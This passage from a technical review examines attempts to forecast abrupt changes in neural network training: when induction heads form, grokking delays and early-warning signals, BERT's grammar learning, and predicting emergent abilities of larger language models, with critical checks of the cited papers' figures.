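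Despite these gaps, the formula is useful for planning. OLMo, another public family of models, has checkpoints every 1,000 steps, so the earliest one comes after 4 billion tokens, probably too late to show the heads forming. Even a forecast that was off by half would have shown the need for more checkpoints near the start. It would not have shown which settings make the best model. In the runs with a context of 1,024, larger batches made the heads form earlier, but the final loss on new text was lowest with a batch of 64.

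### Whether the heads form at all

The date is meaningful only if induction heads would help the model predict the data. Aoyama and colleagues describe the data with two numbers. Frequency, P_A, is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the same context. Reliability, P_B, is the share of those repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before.

For example, the sentence "Anna met Ben in Rome and Anna met Carl in Rome" has eleven words, and four of them (the second "Anna", "met", "in" and "Rome") repeat an earlier word, so the frequency is 4/11, or 0.36. The second "Anna" is again followed by "met", and the second "in" is again followed by "Rome", but the second "met" is followed by a new name and the second "Rome" ends the sentence. The reliability is therefore 2/4, or 0.5.

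They generated artificial text from the word-pair statistics of real English, set the two numbers to chosen values, and trained 60 models, each with a context of 64. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the highest prefix-matching score at the end of training:

PS = σ(4.299 (0.472 ln P_A + 1.251 ln P_B + 2.322))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The curve reaches 0.5 when the inner bracket is zero, and solving for P_B gives the boundary

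P_B = 0.156 P_A^(−0.378)

Reliability must be above about 0.20 if half of all tokens are repeats, 0.37 if one in ten is, and 0.89 if one in a hundred is. The score is more than twice as sensitive to reliability as to frequency, so a rare pattern that nearly always holds teaches induction better than a common one that usually fails.

Near the boundary, whether induction heads form depends on other properties of the data. In a third experiment, with fully artificial languages, a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3 produced induction heads in only one of nine kinds of data. In that data, a few words were very common and most were rare, as in real language, and words in the same category behaved alike.

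The boundary predicts wrongly when applied to the averages of ordinary text. In the web text from the first experiment, contexts of 64 tokens have an average frequency of 0.17 and an average reliability of 0.07. At that frequency, induction heads should form only if reliability is above 0.30, yet they formed anyway. Part of the mismatch arises because the researchers' artificial text contains repeats only in the second half of each sequence. Allowing for this lowers the boundary to about 0.23, which is still more than three times the web text's average reliability.

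The more likely explanation is that real text repeats itself unevenly. A first name may predict the surname nearly every time, while "the" predicts almost nothing, and an average over both hides the reliable cases. The artificial text gave every token the same chance of repeating, and Aoyama and colleagues leave open whether that imitates language well. To use the boundary on a real dataset, a forecaster would need to know how reliability varies from word to word and have a rule that accounts for it.

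### Why the wait grows with the length of the context in theory

Some researchers have tried to derive the timing from the equations of training. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) studied a network that receives T random vectors of d numbers each and must output a fixed linear function of the last one. The network has to learn the function and learn to attend only to that vector.

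At first it attends to all T vectors equally, so the relevant one makes up only 1/T of what the network reads, and the function is slow to learn. The attention has nothing to learn from until the function has begun to form. After that, each improves the signal for the other, much like the two weights in a linear network, and the loss drops sharply. If ε is the fraction by which the loss has to fall, the network leaves the plateau at about

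t = (T√d / 2) ln(2εT√d)

for a learning rate of one. (The version in the main text omits the 2 inside the logarithm, but the derivation in the appendix has it.) Doubling the length of the sequence slightly more than doubles the wait. This is a forecast before the run, with no fitted constants, and it scaled in the same way as the plateaus in simulations of this network.

In a standard two-layer transformer, the wait still followed a power law, but it grew as T^0.80 instead of roughly T, and as d^1.29 instead of roughly √d. Zucchet and colleagues traced the differences to the architecture, the details of the task and the optimizer. Replacing Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each parameter, with ordinary stochastic gradient descent made the transition happen much later and made it more sensitive to the task's difficulty. This is good evidence that the exponents of 0.37 and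 0.62 may not carry over to other training methods.

They then turned to associative recall, which induction heads can solve. The model sees a list of pairs such as K 4, M 7, R 2, followed by M, and must answer 7. The number of steps before it reached 5 per cent accuracy was close to

0.55 V^0.79 N^2.25

where V is the number of different tokens and N the number of pairs. Doubling the number of pairs makes the wait nearly five times as long. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that the exponent is so high because the model has to learn two attention patterns at once, and each adds to it.

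Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, proved a similar result for a simplified transformer on nearly the same task. They showed that training from zero weights changes only 19 combinations of the weights, however large the model is. In their experiments, three of these made up the induction head:

- The output weight γ copies whatever the second layer has retrieved.
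- The second-layer weight β makes the final item attend to the label whose own item matches it.
- The first-layer weight α makes each label attend to the item just before it.

γ grows first, then β, then α. Untrained attention averages the whole list, so the right answer makes up about 1/N of its output. This is enough for γ to grow in a time proportional to N. The second layer then has to match items using the first layer's output, which is also diluted by a factor of about N because that layer is untrained. The signal for β is therefore proportional to 1/N², and β needs a time proportional to N². Once β has grown, α has a strong signal and follows quickly, so the total time grows as N².

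The proof of the timing assumes that only these three weights can change, that training uses the whole data distribution at every step, that all items are at right angles to each other, and that the final item always matches the last pair. Simulations by Muşat and colleagues matched the N² growth.

The predicted order does not match what happens in language models. In the theory, α forms last. In language models, α corresponds to the previous-token head, and Hoogland and colleagues found such heads forming in the LLC stage before the one in which induction heads appeared. Howe's alarm also depends on previous-token heads forming first. The task may explain the difference. Knowing the previous word helps to predict ordinary text even without induction, so a language model can learn early to look it up, whereas in the list task this is useless until the second layer can use it. If so, the order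 in which the parts form depends on the data, and a theory based on a task with only one use for each part can predict the wrong order.

### Longer contexts in the two settings

The theories also seem to contradict the formula of Aoyama and colleagues. Longer contexts delay induction heads in associative recall and in the simplified transformer, but reduce the number of updates needed to form them in language models.

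Their explanation is that a longer context gives the model more tokens to learn from at each update, contains more repeated pairs, and adds distractors that make the right token harder to find. They think the first two effects dominate in ordinary language modelling, while the recall task isolates the third. This is plausible because a language model learns from its prediction at every position, so doubling the context doubles the number of predictions per update. In the list tasks, the model is scored only on its final answer, and a longer list just makes that answer harder to find.

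The explanation also implies that the benefits of extra tokens and extra repetition should level off as contexts grow, and the difficulty of retrieval could then matter more. In runs with a batch of 128 and contexts from 64 to 4,096, Aoyama and colleagues saw signs that the heads emerged later again at the longest contexts. They suggest that the formula may hold only before this reversal, but they don't know whether retrieval difficulty caused the delay or whether other settings would show it too.

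It is also unclear how much repetition affects the emergence date. With the context length fixed, raising the share of text passages that contained repeated pairs made the score rise faster, but the shift in the emergence date was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). Zucchet and colleagues found that repetition within the context made recall emerge up to four times sooner. In the language models, the fitted exponents are 0.37 for batch size and 0.62 for context length, whereas they would be equal if tokens per update were the only influence. Doubling the context length while halving the batch size would keep tokens per update constant and isolate any other effect of context length. The formula predicts emergence after 16 per cent fewer updates in that case, while a delay would suggest that longer contexts make retrieval harder.

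## Grokking, early-warning signals and laws for the delay

Induction heads form while a language model's training loss is still falling, and tests can track their formation. Grokking gives fewer visible signs of progress, because the network fits its training data long before it does well on new data. Power and colleagues first reported grokking in 2022, in small transformers learning modular arithmetic.

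Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) give a typical example in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97, using half of the 9,409 possible number pairs and keeping the rest for testing. In nine of ten runs, the network had passed 99 per cent accuracy on the training pairs by step 800. It reached 99 per cent on the test pairs only between steps 1,600 and 2,200.

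Neither training nor test accuracy can be used to forecast grokking, because during the plateau training accuracy is already at its maximum and test accuracy stays low until the transition begins. Xu (2026) points out in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* that a network with perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy may be about to grok or may never do so. Forecasting therefore requires either another quantity that changes during the plateau or a theory of how long the plateau lasts.

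### Progress measures

Nanda, Chan and colleagues looked for such quantities in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). They began by reverse-engineering a small transformer that had already grokked modular addition, and found that it added numbers using waves of a few frequencies. Kunin and colleagues later derived the same solution from the equations of training.

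Once Nanda's team knew the frequencies, they calculated two new losses for the saved checkpoints. The restricted loss uses only the part of the output built from those frequencies, so it falls as the wave method begins to work. The excluded loss scores the rest of the output on the training data, so it rises as the network comes to depend on the waves for answers it had memorized. Both changed well before test accuracy did. The wave method had developed gradually alongside the memorized answers, and test accuracy jumped when the network lost most of the memorization.

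This is good evidence that the network makes steady progress during the plateau, but it isn't a forecast, because the frequencies came from the end of the run and a network with different initial weights generally ends up with different ones. Truong and colleagues used a similar measure in 2026, with the same limitation. They picked 21 frequencies by averaging over networks that had already grokked, then tracked how much of each network's output lay outside them. That share fell from about 12 per cent before grokking to a quarter of one per cent after it. During a run, an observer could check whether the weights were concentrating on any small set of frequencies, but would still have to know to look for waves, and how concentrated they must be before test accuracy rises.

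In *Predicting Grokking Long Before It Happens* (2023), Notsawo and colleagues tried to predict grokking without any knowledge of its mechanism. They noticed slow oscillations early in the loss curves of networks that later grokked, and measured them by applying a Fourier transform to the first part of the curve. This method took little compute and could predict whether a network would grok if it trained for long enough, but not when it would.

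### Taking two batches in both orders

Xu's signal, the commutator defect, also requires no knowledge of the mechanism. The work is a February 2026 preprint by a single author, Yongzhong Xu, who lists no institution.

To measure the defect, copy the network twice and choose two random batches of training data, A and B. Train the first copy for one step on A and then one on B. Train the second copy on B and then A. If the loss slopes evenly, the order makes no difference and both copies end up with the same parameters. If it curves, the first step changes the gradient for the second, and the copies end up slightly apart. The defect is the distance between them, divided by the lengths of the two steps:

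D = |θ_AB − θ_BA| / (|η g_A| · |η g_B|)

where g_A and g_B are the gradients on the two batches and η is the step size.

In an example with one parameter x, the loss on batch A is ½x² and the loss on batch B is ½(x − 0.1)², so the two minima are close together, at 0 and 0.1. Starting from x = 1 with η = 0.1, taking A first leads to 0.820 and taking B first leads to 0.819, a difference of 0.001. The individual steps from x = 1 have lengths 0.1 and 0.09, so D is 0.001/(0.1 × 0.09), or about 0.11. Starting from x = 0.2, much closer to both minima, the difference is again 0.001, but the steps have lengths 0.02 and 0.01, so D is 5.

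The curvature is the same everywhere in this example, yet the defect grows 45-fold because the gradients shrink. Xu treats the defect as a proxy for the curvature of the loss, but in a network that has nearly fitted its training data, a rise in the defect may partly reflect shrinking gradients. How much this matters depends on the loss, because with the usual classification loss the curvature also shrinks as the network's predictions become more confident.

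Xu measured the defect every 100 to 500 steps with five pairs of batches. The alarm goes off when the median defect exceeds both 20 and ten times its level at the start of training. Xu counts a run as having grokked once test accuracy has reached 98 per cent in three successive evaluations.

One of the two tasks was SCAN, in which a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into lists of actions. Of 13 runs, 12 grokked. The alarm went off before grokking in 11 of these and never went off in the other. In the second task, Dyck, a network trained on only 50 strings states how deeply nested each parenthesis in a string is. Of 16 runs, 15 grokked. According to the results table, the alarm came first in all 15, but another passage counts only 14, and the formula for Dyck also uses 14. The lead times ranged from 200 to 112,000 steps.

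### Why the alarm gives no date

Leads as long as these would be valuable if the alarm also indicated how long the wait would be. In several runs it went off at the same step and grokking followed at very different times:

| Task | Learning rate | Alarm (step) | Grokking (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN | 0.0005 | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| SCAN | 0.0001 | 1,000 | 7,200 |
| SCAN | 0.00005 | 1,000 | 14,500 |
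| Dyck | 0.001 | 200 | 2,900 |
| Dyck | 0.001 | 200 | 4,400 |
| Dyck | 0.001 | 200 | 7,500 |

The last three runs differ only in their random seed, and the alarm doesn't separate them even when the learning rate is known. In three other Dyck runs, at a learning rate of 0.0001, the networks with earlier alarms grokked later. The alarm went off at steps 1,000, 9,000 and 13,500, and the networks grokked at steps 44,000, 32,000 and 29,000, respectively.

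Xu proposes that a power law makes the window predictable. For SCAN it is

lead = 0.149 G^1.18

where G is the step at which the network groks. It fits the 11 runs closely, with an R² of 0.990. For Dyck the exponent is 1.13 and R² is 0.908, and Xu's earlier work on modular arithmetic gave an exponent of 1.27.

A forecaster wants to know G, but G appears on both sides of the equation, because the lead is G minus the step of the alarm. Solving for G gives two solutions, about 2,600 and 33,000, when the alarm comes at step 1,000, and none when it comes later than about step 2,400. Yet one of the SCAN alarms came at step 3,000, in a network that grokked at step 115,000. For that network the formula gives a lead of about 140,000 steps, which would put the alarm before the start of training.

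The close fit is also weak evidence that the defect can predict when a network will grok. Suppose the defect always rose at step 1,000. A network that grokked at step 2,000 would have a lead of 1,000 steps, and one that grokked at step 100,000 would have a lead of 99,000. The second network takes 50 times as long to grok and has 99 times the lead, which corresponds to an exponent of 1.17. A signal with no information about when grokking will happen would therefore produce almost the exponent Xu found for SCAN. An exponent above 1 mainly shows that the signal comes early and that its timing varies much less than the timing of grokking.

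How early the signal comes also depends on how grokking is defined. In a separate analysis of the three Dyck runs in the table, Xu counts a network as having grokked when it first reaches 95 per cent, which reduces the average lead from about 4,700 steps to 800. During much of the longer lead, the network had already started to generalize but was not yet reliable.

### Runs that never grok

The alarm might still help predict that grokking will eventually happen, provided it does not go off in runs that never grok. Xu trained six controls without weight decay, the steady shrinking of the weights, and reports no false positives among them. By this Xu means only that none of the six grokked, and does not report whether the defect crossed its threshold in any of them. The tables also omit the one SCAN run and the one Dyck run that failed to grok.

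There is some reason to expect false alarms. Xu mentions that in the earlier work on modular arithmetic, curvature grew 30- to 50-fold in networks that did not grok, while the alarm requires only a tenfold rise, along with the minimum of 20. The tables also omit when each network finished fitting its training data, so it is hard to tell whether the alarm marks anything more than the end of memorization.

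A second measurement could help here, as it did for Howe's induction alarm. Shortly before grokking on Dyck, the difference between the two copies of the network aligned two to three times as strongly with the directions in which the weights had been moving as with random directions. This did not happen in the controls. Xu did not combine the two measurements into one alarm and test it on new runs.

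Xu also tried to change the defect on purpose. Xu found the main directions in which the weights move during an ordinary run, then retrained from the same starting weights with one of four changes. The results for modular arithmetic come from the earlier work.

| Change | Modular arithmetic | SCAN | Dyck |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large push that raises the defect | No effect | Did not grok | About half the time |
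| Repeated small noise | No effect | Faster | About 40% faster |
| Removing the gradient outside the main directions | Did not grok | 2.3 times slower | About 50% slower |
| Penalizing that part of the gradient | Did not grok | Did not grok | Slower |

Xu reports that noise speeds up grokking on SCAN by 32 per cent relative to the fastest ordinary run, but the step counts (about 8,500 against 9,500) give only 11 per cent. The results in the lower half of the table are more consistent, and indicate that networks need to move outside their main directions to grok, or at least to grok on time. They do not establish that the defect drives grokking, because removing part of the gradient takes away much more than the defect. The same push also halves the wait on one task, does nothing on another and ruins a third, so a large defect does not by itself determine what happens next.

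### A delay that can be proved

Theories of the delay start from weight decay. In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) prove that weight decay can cause a delay in ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. (Mingyue Xu, the first author, is not the Xu who wrote about the commutator defect.) The paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning, so it has been peer reviewed, unlike the preprints in this field.

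The model multiplies a fixed list of features by adjustable weights and adds up the results. It has more weights than training examples. In the simplest case that they consider, the right answer is always zero, so training only has to get rid of the random weights the model started with. Each direction in the space of weights then behaves independently. If the training inputs have an average squared size s along a direction, one step of gradient descent multiplies the weight in that direction by

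1 − η(s + λ)

Here η is the learning rate and λ the strength of weight decay (and no longer the LLC).

With more weights than examples, there are directions in which the training inputs do not vary at all, so s is zero. The data exert no pull there, and weight decay alone shrinks the weight, by a factor of 1 − ηλ per step. These directions have no effect on the training error. They do affect the test error, because new inputs vary along them. The part of the test error that they cause shrinks by about 2ηλ per step, and cutting it by a factor R takes

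ln R / (2ηλ)

steps. With η = 0.1, s = 1 and λ = 0.001, the training error falls a hundredfold in 22 steps, while the same fall in this part of the test error takes 23,000. Weakening the decay tenfold raises the second number to 230,000 and leaves the first practically unchanged.

Xu and colleagues prove a general theorem for any target that the model can represent, given enough examples and features. Gradient descent fits the training data early, the test error stays above a chosen level long afterwards, and eventually it becomes arbitrarily small. They give a lower bound on the delay in terms of the training settings, and a weak enough weight decay makes the delay as long as desired. The bound is a forecast available before the run, but it gives only the minimum delay, not the time at which the test error will fall.

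In this model the features are fixed, and it generalizes after the delay because leftover random weights have faded. A long delay followed by good test performance therefore does not prove that a new structure has formed inside a network. In modular addition, however, the waves do form during the plateau. Xu and colleagues report that in networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, the delay depends on the training settings in qualitatively the same way as in their theorem.

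### The norm-separation law

In a March 2026 preprint, Truong Xuan Khanh, Truong Quynh Hoa, Luu Duc Trung and Phan Thanh Duc apply similar reasoning to transformers. The first three work at H&K Research Studio, part of the Hanoi company Clevix, and the fourth works at the Banking Academy of Vietnam.

They measure the size of a network by V, the sum of its squared weights. A network that has memorized its training pairs has a large V. The wave solution fits them equally well with a much smaller one. Once the network has memorized, the data no longer pull strongly on the weights, and weight decay shrinks V exponentially until it reaches the level of the wave solution. The time this takes is

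delay ≈ (1/γ) ln(V_mem / V_post)

where V_mem is the size at memorization, V_post the size after grokking, and γ the fraction by which V shrinks per step. Since γ is roughly proportional to ηλ, doubling either the learning rate or the weight decay should halve the delay if the two sizes stay the same.

Truong and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds of this form that differ only by a constant factor. The proofs assume that the gradient of the training loss is zero while the weights shrink. But weight decay alone would shrink every weight in the same proportion, which makes a memorized table smaller without turning it into a rule. The gradient has to rearrange the weights, and the law contains no term for how long that takes. It gives the time at which V is small enough and assumes that the weights are rearranged as fast as they shrink.

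Tests of the law covered 293 training runs: 258 on modular addition, 20 on modular multiplication and 15 on sparse parity. The strongest support came from varying the weight decay, λ. All 40 networks trained with λ between 0.1 and 1 grokked. As λ rose tenfold across that range, the average step at which they grokked fell about sixfold, from 12,700 to 2,100.

The learning rate fits much less well. Lowering it from 0.002 to 0.0001, a factor of 20, raised the average grokking step from 840 to 100,350, a factor of about 120. If grokking time were inversely proportional to the learning rate, the product of the two would be constant, but it rises sixfold. Truong and colleagues suggest that the size at memorization may itself depend on the learning rate. They count the result as confirmation because a straight line fitted to grokking time against the inverse of the learning rate has an R² of 0.92.

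They also varied the modulus p, with seven runs for each value. These are three of the seven values, with η = 0.001 and λ = 1:

| p | V_mem | V_post | Actual delay | Published prediction | Prediction from the measured γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 5,366 | 188 | 2,086 | 1,679 | 2,310 |
| 97 | 4,297 | 307 | 950 | 1,322 | 1,820 |
| 127 | 3,207 | 428 | 585 | 1,004 | 1,390 |

Truong and colleagues say they calculated the predictions from the measured rate of shrinkage, which averaged 0.00145 per step. But for all seven moduli, the published predictions match a rate of 0.002, which is 2ηλ, the rate at which V would shrink under weight decay alone. With the measured rate (last column), the predictions for the two larger moduli are at least about twice the actual delay.

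Either version of the law gets the direction right, with a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and actual delays over the 49 runs. But from the smallest modulus to the largest, the actual delay falls by a factor of 3.6 and the predicted delay by a factor of only 1.7. The gap is larger for multiplication, which at p = 97 takes 3.5 times as long as addition to grok after memorization, although ln(V_mem/V_post) is only about a fifth larger. Something besides the ratio of sizes must be setting the delay, and the time needed to build the new solution is an obvious candidate.

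The law also implies that a delay can occur only if V is larger at memorization than after grokking. The sparse parity results are consistent with this. In all 15 runs, V ended up higher than it had been at memorization, and the networks learned the training and test data together. The results at λ = 2 are harder to reconcile with the law. The two values of V were almost equal, so the predicted delay is zero, but three of the ten networks grokked after an average of more than 40,000 steps. The law fits these networks only if they took nearly that long to memorize.

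Yıldırım (2026), whose experiments Truong and colleagues describe, tested the role of size more directly by building a transformer whose internal signals have a fixed length. On addition modulo 113, it grokked about 22 times sooner at one learning rate, and without weight decay it skipped the memorization plateau. This constraint did not speed up learning on a task about combining permutations.

### Predicting the delay during a run

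Truong and colleagues propose a procedure for applying the law, starting when training accuracy reaches 99 per cent. At that point they can read off the size at memorization directly. To estimate the other two numbers, the rate of shrinkage and the level at which V should settle, they propose following V for another 100 steps and fitting an exponential curve to it. They recommend training for one and a half times the predicted delay before giving up.

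In 60 runs that differed only in their seeds, the formula's predicted delay was off by 34.6 per cent on average and was too long in 57 runs. The error is partly due to chance, because the delay itself varies by about 19 per cent between seeds. Still, on the ten runs with individually reported results, guessing 1,000 steps every time gives an error of 12 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for the formula. Someone could make such a guess after a run or two with the same settings, so the formula's value would have to be shown on new settings, where the guess is not available.

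It is also doubtful whether the procedure works without knowing how the run ends. The predictions listed for those ten runs use the size of the network after it had grokked. Truong and colleagues' error range for the same runs centres on 31 per cent, so at least this part of the accuracy figure appears to depend on the final size. In an unfinished run, the forecaster would have to estimate that size from the first 100 steps of the curve. At the measured rate, V completes only about 13 per cent of its fall in that time, and small errors in the fit could change the estimated end point greatly.

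The alternative is to take the final size from earlier runs or from a short pilot run with strong weight decay. Truong and colleagues suggest the pilot run for tasks whose solution is unknown. This makes the procedure a forecast fitted on other runs and updated with one measurement from the current run. Truong and colleagues leave predicting the two sizes in advance to later work. Lakkapragada's free-energy test of the delay had the same difficulty, since it required values from after the transition.

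As Xu and colleagues note, Gromov showed in 2023 that two-layer networks can grok modular arithmetic without weight decay. A law in which the delay is proportional to 1/λ therefore can't cover every case of grokking, because the delay would be infinite when the weight decay λ is zero.

### Whether a network will grok at all

Network size also matters, but none of these formulas includes it. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, treat grokking as a race between memorizing and generalizing. A network groks if it memorizes before it finds the general rule. In the other order, test accuracy rises together with training accuracy, without a delay.

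Song and Ye, both at Harvard College, timed the two processes separately in small transformers. For the first, they replaced the answers with random ones, which a network can only memorize. For the second, they used modular division and recorded when test accuracy reached 99 per cent. The time to memorize depended almost entirely on how much of the network's capacity the data would fill. They estimated the capacity at 0.785 bits per parameter and found

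T_mem ≈ 12.07 e^(11.11 f)

where T_mem is in epochs (passes through the training data) and f is the number of bits in the answers divided by the capacity.

For division modulo 97 with half of the pairs in the training set, the answers contain about 30,900 bits. A network with 100,000 parameters can hold 78,500 bits, so the answers fill a fraction f = 0.39 of its capacity, and memorizing them takes about 950 epochs. A network with a million parameters needs about 19 epochs. The time to generalize also falls with size, but less steeply, so at some size memorizing becomes faster than generalizing. Above roughly that size, Song and Ye found a delay in all ten of their runs at each setting. Smaller networks often generalized without a delay, even when they had ample capacity to memorize. Across different primes, the size at which the two times cross tracked the size at which the delay actually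 appeared, with a consistent offset.

Using laws fitted to primes up to 139, Song and Ye then predicted that for primes above about 168, the two times would no longer cross and no size of network would grok consistently. At 197 and 199, none of the sizes they tried showed a delay in all ten runs. They caution that 168 is not an exact boundary. The test is also lenient in one respect, because a single run without a delay counts a size as not grokking consistently.

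Even so, this prediction went further beyond its data than the other grokking forecasts did, and it was about whether the delay would occur at all. It is harder to apply to a new task. The time to memorize can be measured on random answers without knowing the rule, but the time to generalize has to be measured on networks that have already learned the rule. In a network that groks, that time is when grokking happens.

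## Abilities that appear during language-model pretraining

Researchers can describe how a small network adds numbers on a clock face, or how an induction head continues a repeated phrase. For most abilities a language model learns in pretraining, the long first round of training on general text, they can only test for the behaviour. They therefore have to forecast these abilities from test scores, partial signs inside the network, or the history of other models.

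### Grammar in BERT

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Schwartz-Ziv and colleagues looked for an internal sign of grammar in BERT, an older kind of language model that fills in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. (Angelica Chen, the first author, is not the Chen who worked on the toy model of superposition.) They trained BERT with three random seeds and followed it for 300,000 steps.

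They measured whether the model's attention heads link words that belong together grammatically. In "the bird builds ugly nests", for example, one head might link "nests" to "ugly" and another to "builds". For each grammatical relation, they picked the head that found the related word most often, then calculated how often these heads were right overall. To test grammatical ability, they used BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. The model gets a pair right if it rates the grammatical one as more probable, so guessing scores 50 per cent.

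Between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps, the attention score rose sharply and the loss began to fall steeply. The attention score then levelled off while the loss kept falling, and grammatical accuracy began to rise sharply. This order was the same for all three seeds.

Chen and colleagues then intervened, adding a term to the loss that either rewarded or penalized attention between related words. These are the averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps:

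| Attention to related words | Loss | Grammar pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalized throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Penalized for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the attention pattern is necessary for complex grammar, but their results support a weaker claim. Models trained with a penalty that suppressed the pattern still did much better than chance. The penalty also made them worse at predicting words in general, which could account for some of their worse grammar. Rewarding the pattern did not improve grammar. Across ordinary runs with different seeds, the strength of the pattern did not correlate with the model's abilities. So the spike in attention signals that grammar is about to improve, but its size does not indicate by how much.

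Using the spike as an early warning would take more work. They date each change by finding the step t at which a curve f bends upward most sharply, which is where

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

is largest. With Δ set to 5,000 steps, as in their example, an observer has to wait another 5,000 steps to calculate this, and the loss is already falling by then. A fixed alarm threshold like Howe's would be quicker, but someone would have to calibrate it and check for false alarms in runs where the pattern forms and grammar does not follow.

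When the spike occurs also depends on what else the network has learned. Penalizing the pattern for a short time made it form sooner and more strongly once the penalty ended. But at about step 6,000, the penalized models learned another way to lower the loss. When the penalty lasted beyond that point, the spike came later and was weaker. After a long enough penalty, there was no clear spike.

### Jumps that come from the scoring rule

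Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that pass-or-fail scoring explains why many abilities seem to appear suddenly as models get larger (recounted in Hong and Hong, 2025, *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*).

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is correct. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰:

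| Accuracy per token | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.60 | 0.006 |
| 0.70 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |

As accuracy per token rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the score on a 100-question test stays near zero. The smaller rise from 0.8 to 0.95 increases the score from 11 to 60.

If a jump appears because a ten-token answer is scored as correct only when every token is right, it is fairly easy to forecast. The forecaster can measure per-token accuracy during the apparent plateau, extend its curve and raise the result to the tenth power. This magnifies small errors, since predicting a per-token accuracy of 0.93 instead of 0.95 lowers the forecast from 0.60 to 0.48. Grokking researchers had to analyze the insides of networks to find a quantity that changed steadily, but per-token accuracy can be measured from the start.

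All-or-nothing scoring does not explain every jump. Chen and colleagues' main attention score is all-or-nothing because it considers only which word receives the most attention, but they still found abrupt changes when they repeated their analysis with continuous measures. The loss, which is also continuous, dropped steeply too. The transitions remained when they plotted the curves against the size of the weights instead of the number of training steps.

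Hong and Hong offer weaker evidence. They trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare one character at a time and found a sudden change in the statistics of its vocabulary that the loss curve did not show. But several of these statistics depend on counting correctly spelled words, and a word is correct only if every letter is. A smooth improvement in spelling could therefore appear as a sudden change in these statistics, as in the ten-token test.

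Schaeffer's team accepted that some jumps might be real. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Schaeffer's team found that 8 per cent of the most abrupt tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, stayed abrupt under better scoring.

### Fine-tuning a small model to forecast a larger one

When every available model is still guessing on a task, a forecaster has no rising curve to extend. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found a way around this in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. Their method predicts the abilities of larger models rather than those that will appear later in the same training run.

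They describe a model's score on a task as flat until the pretraining loss L falls to some value E, and as a rising straight line after that:

score = A max(E − L, 0) + B

B is the score from guessing, and A is the slope of the rise. The aim is to find E for a model given only a few worked examples in its prompt, using models that have not reached E.

Snell and colleagues noticed that fine-tuning a model on examples of the task makes the rise begin at a higher loss, so weaker models show it. More examples move it further. They therefore fine-tuned many checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters on different amounts of data, D, and fitted

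E(D) = k (log D)^α + C

together with the straight-line rule. Reducing D to the handful of examples in a prompt gives the predicted E without fine-tuning.

The predictions were compared with models of 7 and 13 billion parameters on four tests: MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), GSM8K (school mathematics problems), CommonsenseQA and CoLA (judging whether sentences are acceptable). The best estimate was within 0.1 nats of the true E on all four. Leaving out the most advanced checkpoints showed how early a prediction could succeed. On MMLU, the first model to show the ability had used 4.3 times as much computation as the most advanced model needed for the forecast. The ratio was 3.9 on GSM8K, 2.3 on CoLA and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA.

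This is one of the few successful forecasts of an ability whose mechanism is unknown. Snell and colleagues also found that performance on MMLU and CommonsenseQA stays flat and then rises even when they score the probability of the correct answer, so scoring answers as right or wrong does not seem to cause those two rises.

The tolerance of 0.1 nats is generous, though. The method was also applied to APPS, a set of hard programming problems of which Meta's LLaMA 2 models solved almost none. It predicted that performance would rise at a loss about 0.15 nats below that of the largest, 70-billion-parameter model. Reaching that loss would take an estimated 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, so a gap of 0.15 nats can mean a model more than four times as large. Nobody has checked this prediction, since that would require a larger LLaMA 2 trained on the same data. The figure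 of 3.9 for GSM8K is also a little optimistic, because it counts the earliest success even though a later attempt with better checkpoints narrowly failed.

The method could perhaps be adapted to a single run. Models of different sizes with the same pretraining loss scored about the same, and the loss also falls as one model trains. A developer could fine-tune copies of early checkpoints, estimate E, and predict when the main run's loss would reach it. Snell and colleagues fitted their law to a smaller model each time and reported errors in loss, so they did not test a forecast in training steps. The developer would also need to know beforehand which ability to look for and have enough examples of it for fine-tuning.

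### Runs that differ only in their seed

Snell and colleagues assume that a given pretraining loss corresponds to a given level of ability. Zhao and colleagues found cases in which models with the same size, data and settings split into two groups, one with an ability and one without.

In one experiment, researchers trained 200 small transformers of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, some networks did well on the longer numbers and others failed, with few in between. The proportion that succeeded rose fairly gradually with size. If 40 per cent of networks succeed at one size and 60 per cent at the next, the typical network goes from failing to succeeding, and a researcher who trains only one network per size may see a jump in performance.

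There was also a real threshold at three layers when width was fixed at eight heads per layer. No network with fewer layers could handle the longer sums, and successful networks appeared abruptly at three. Most networks succeeded only at sizes well above this threshold, so a single series of runs could easily put it in the wrong place.

Training hundreds of large language models would cost too much, so for MMLU the researchers took a public model with half a billion parameters, replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random weights, and continued training it on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each proportion of MMLU questions. With 5 per cent MMLU questions, nearly every copy scored close to zero. With 10 per cent, the copies split into a group near zero and a group at 25 per cent or above. With more than 20 per cent, all of them scored about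 25 per cent or higher.

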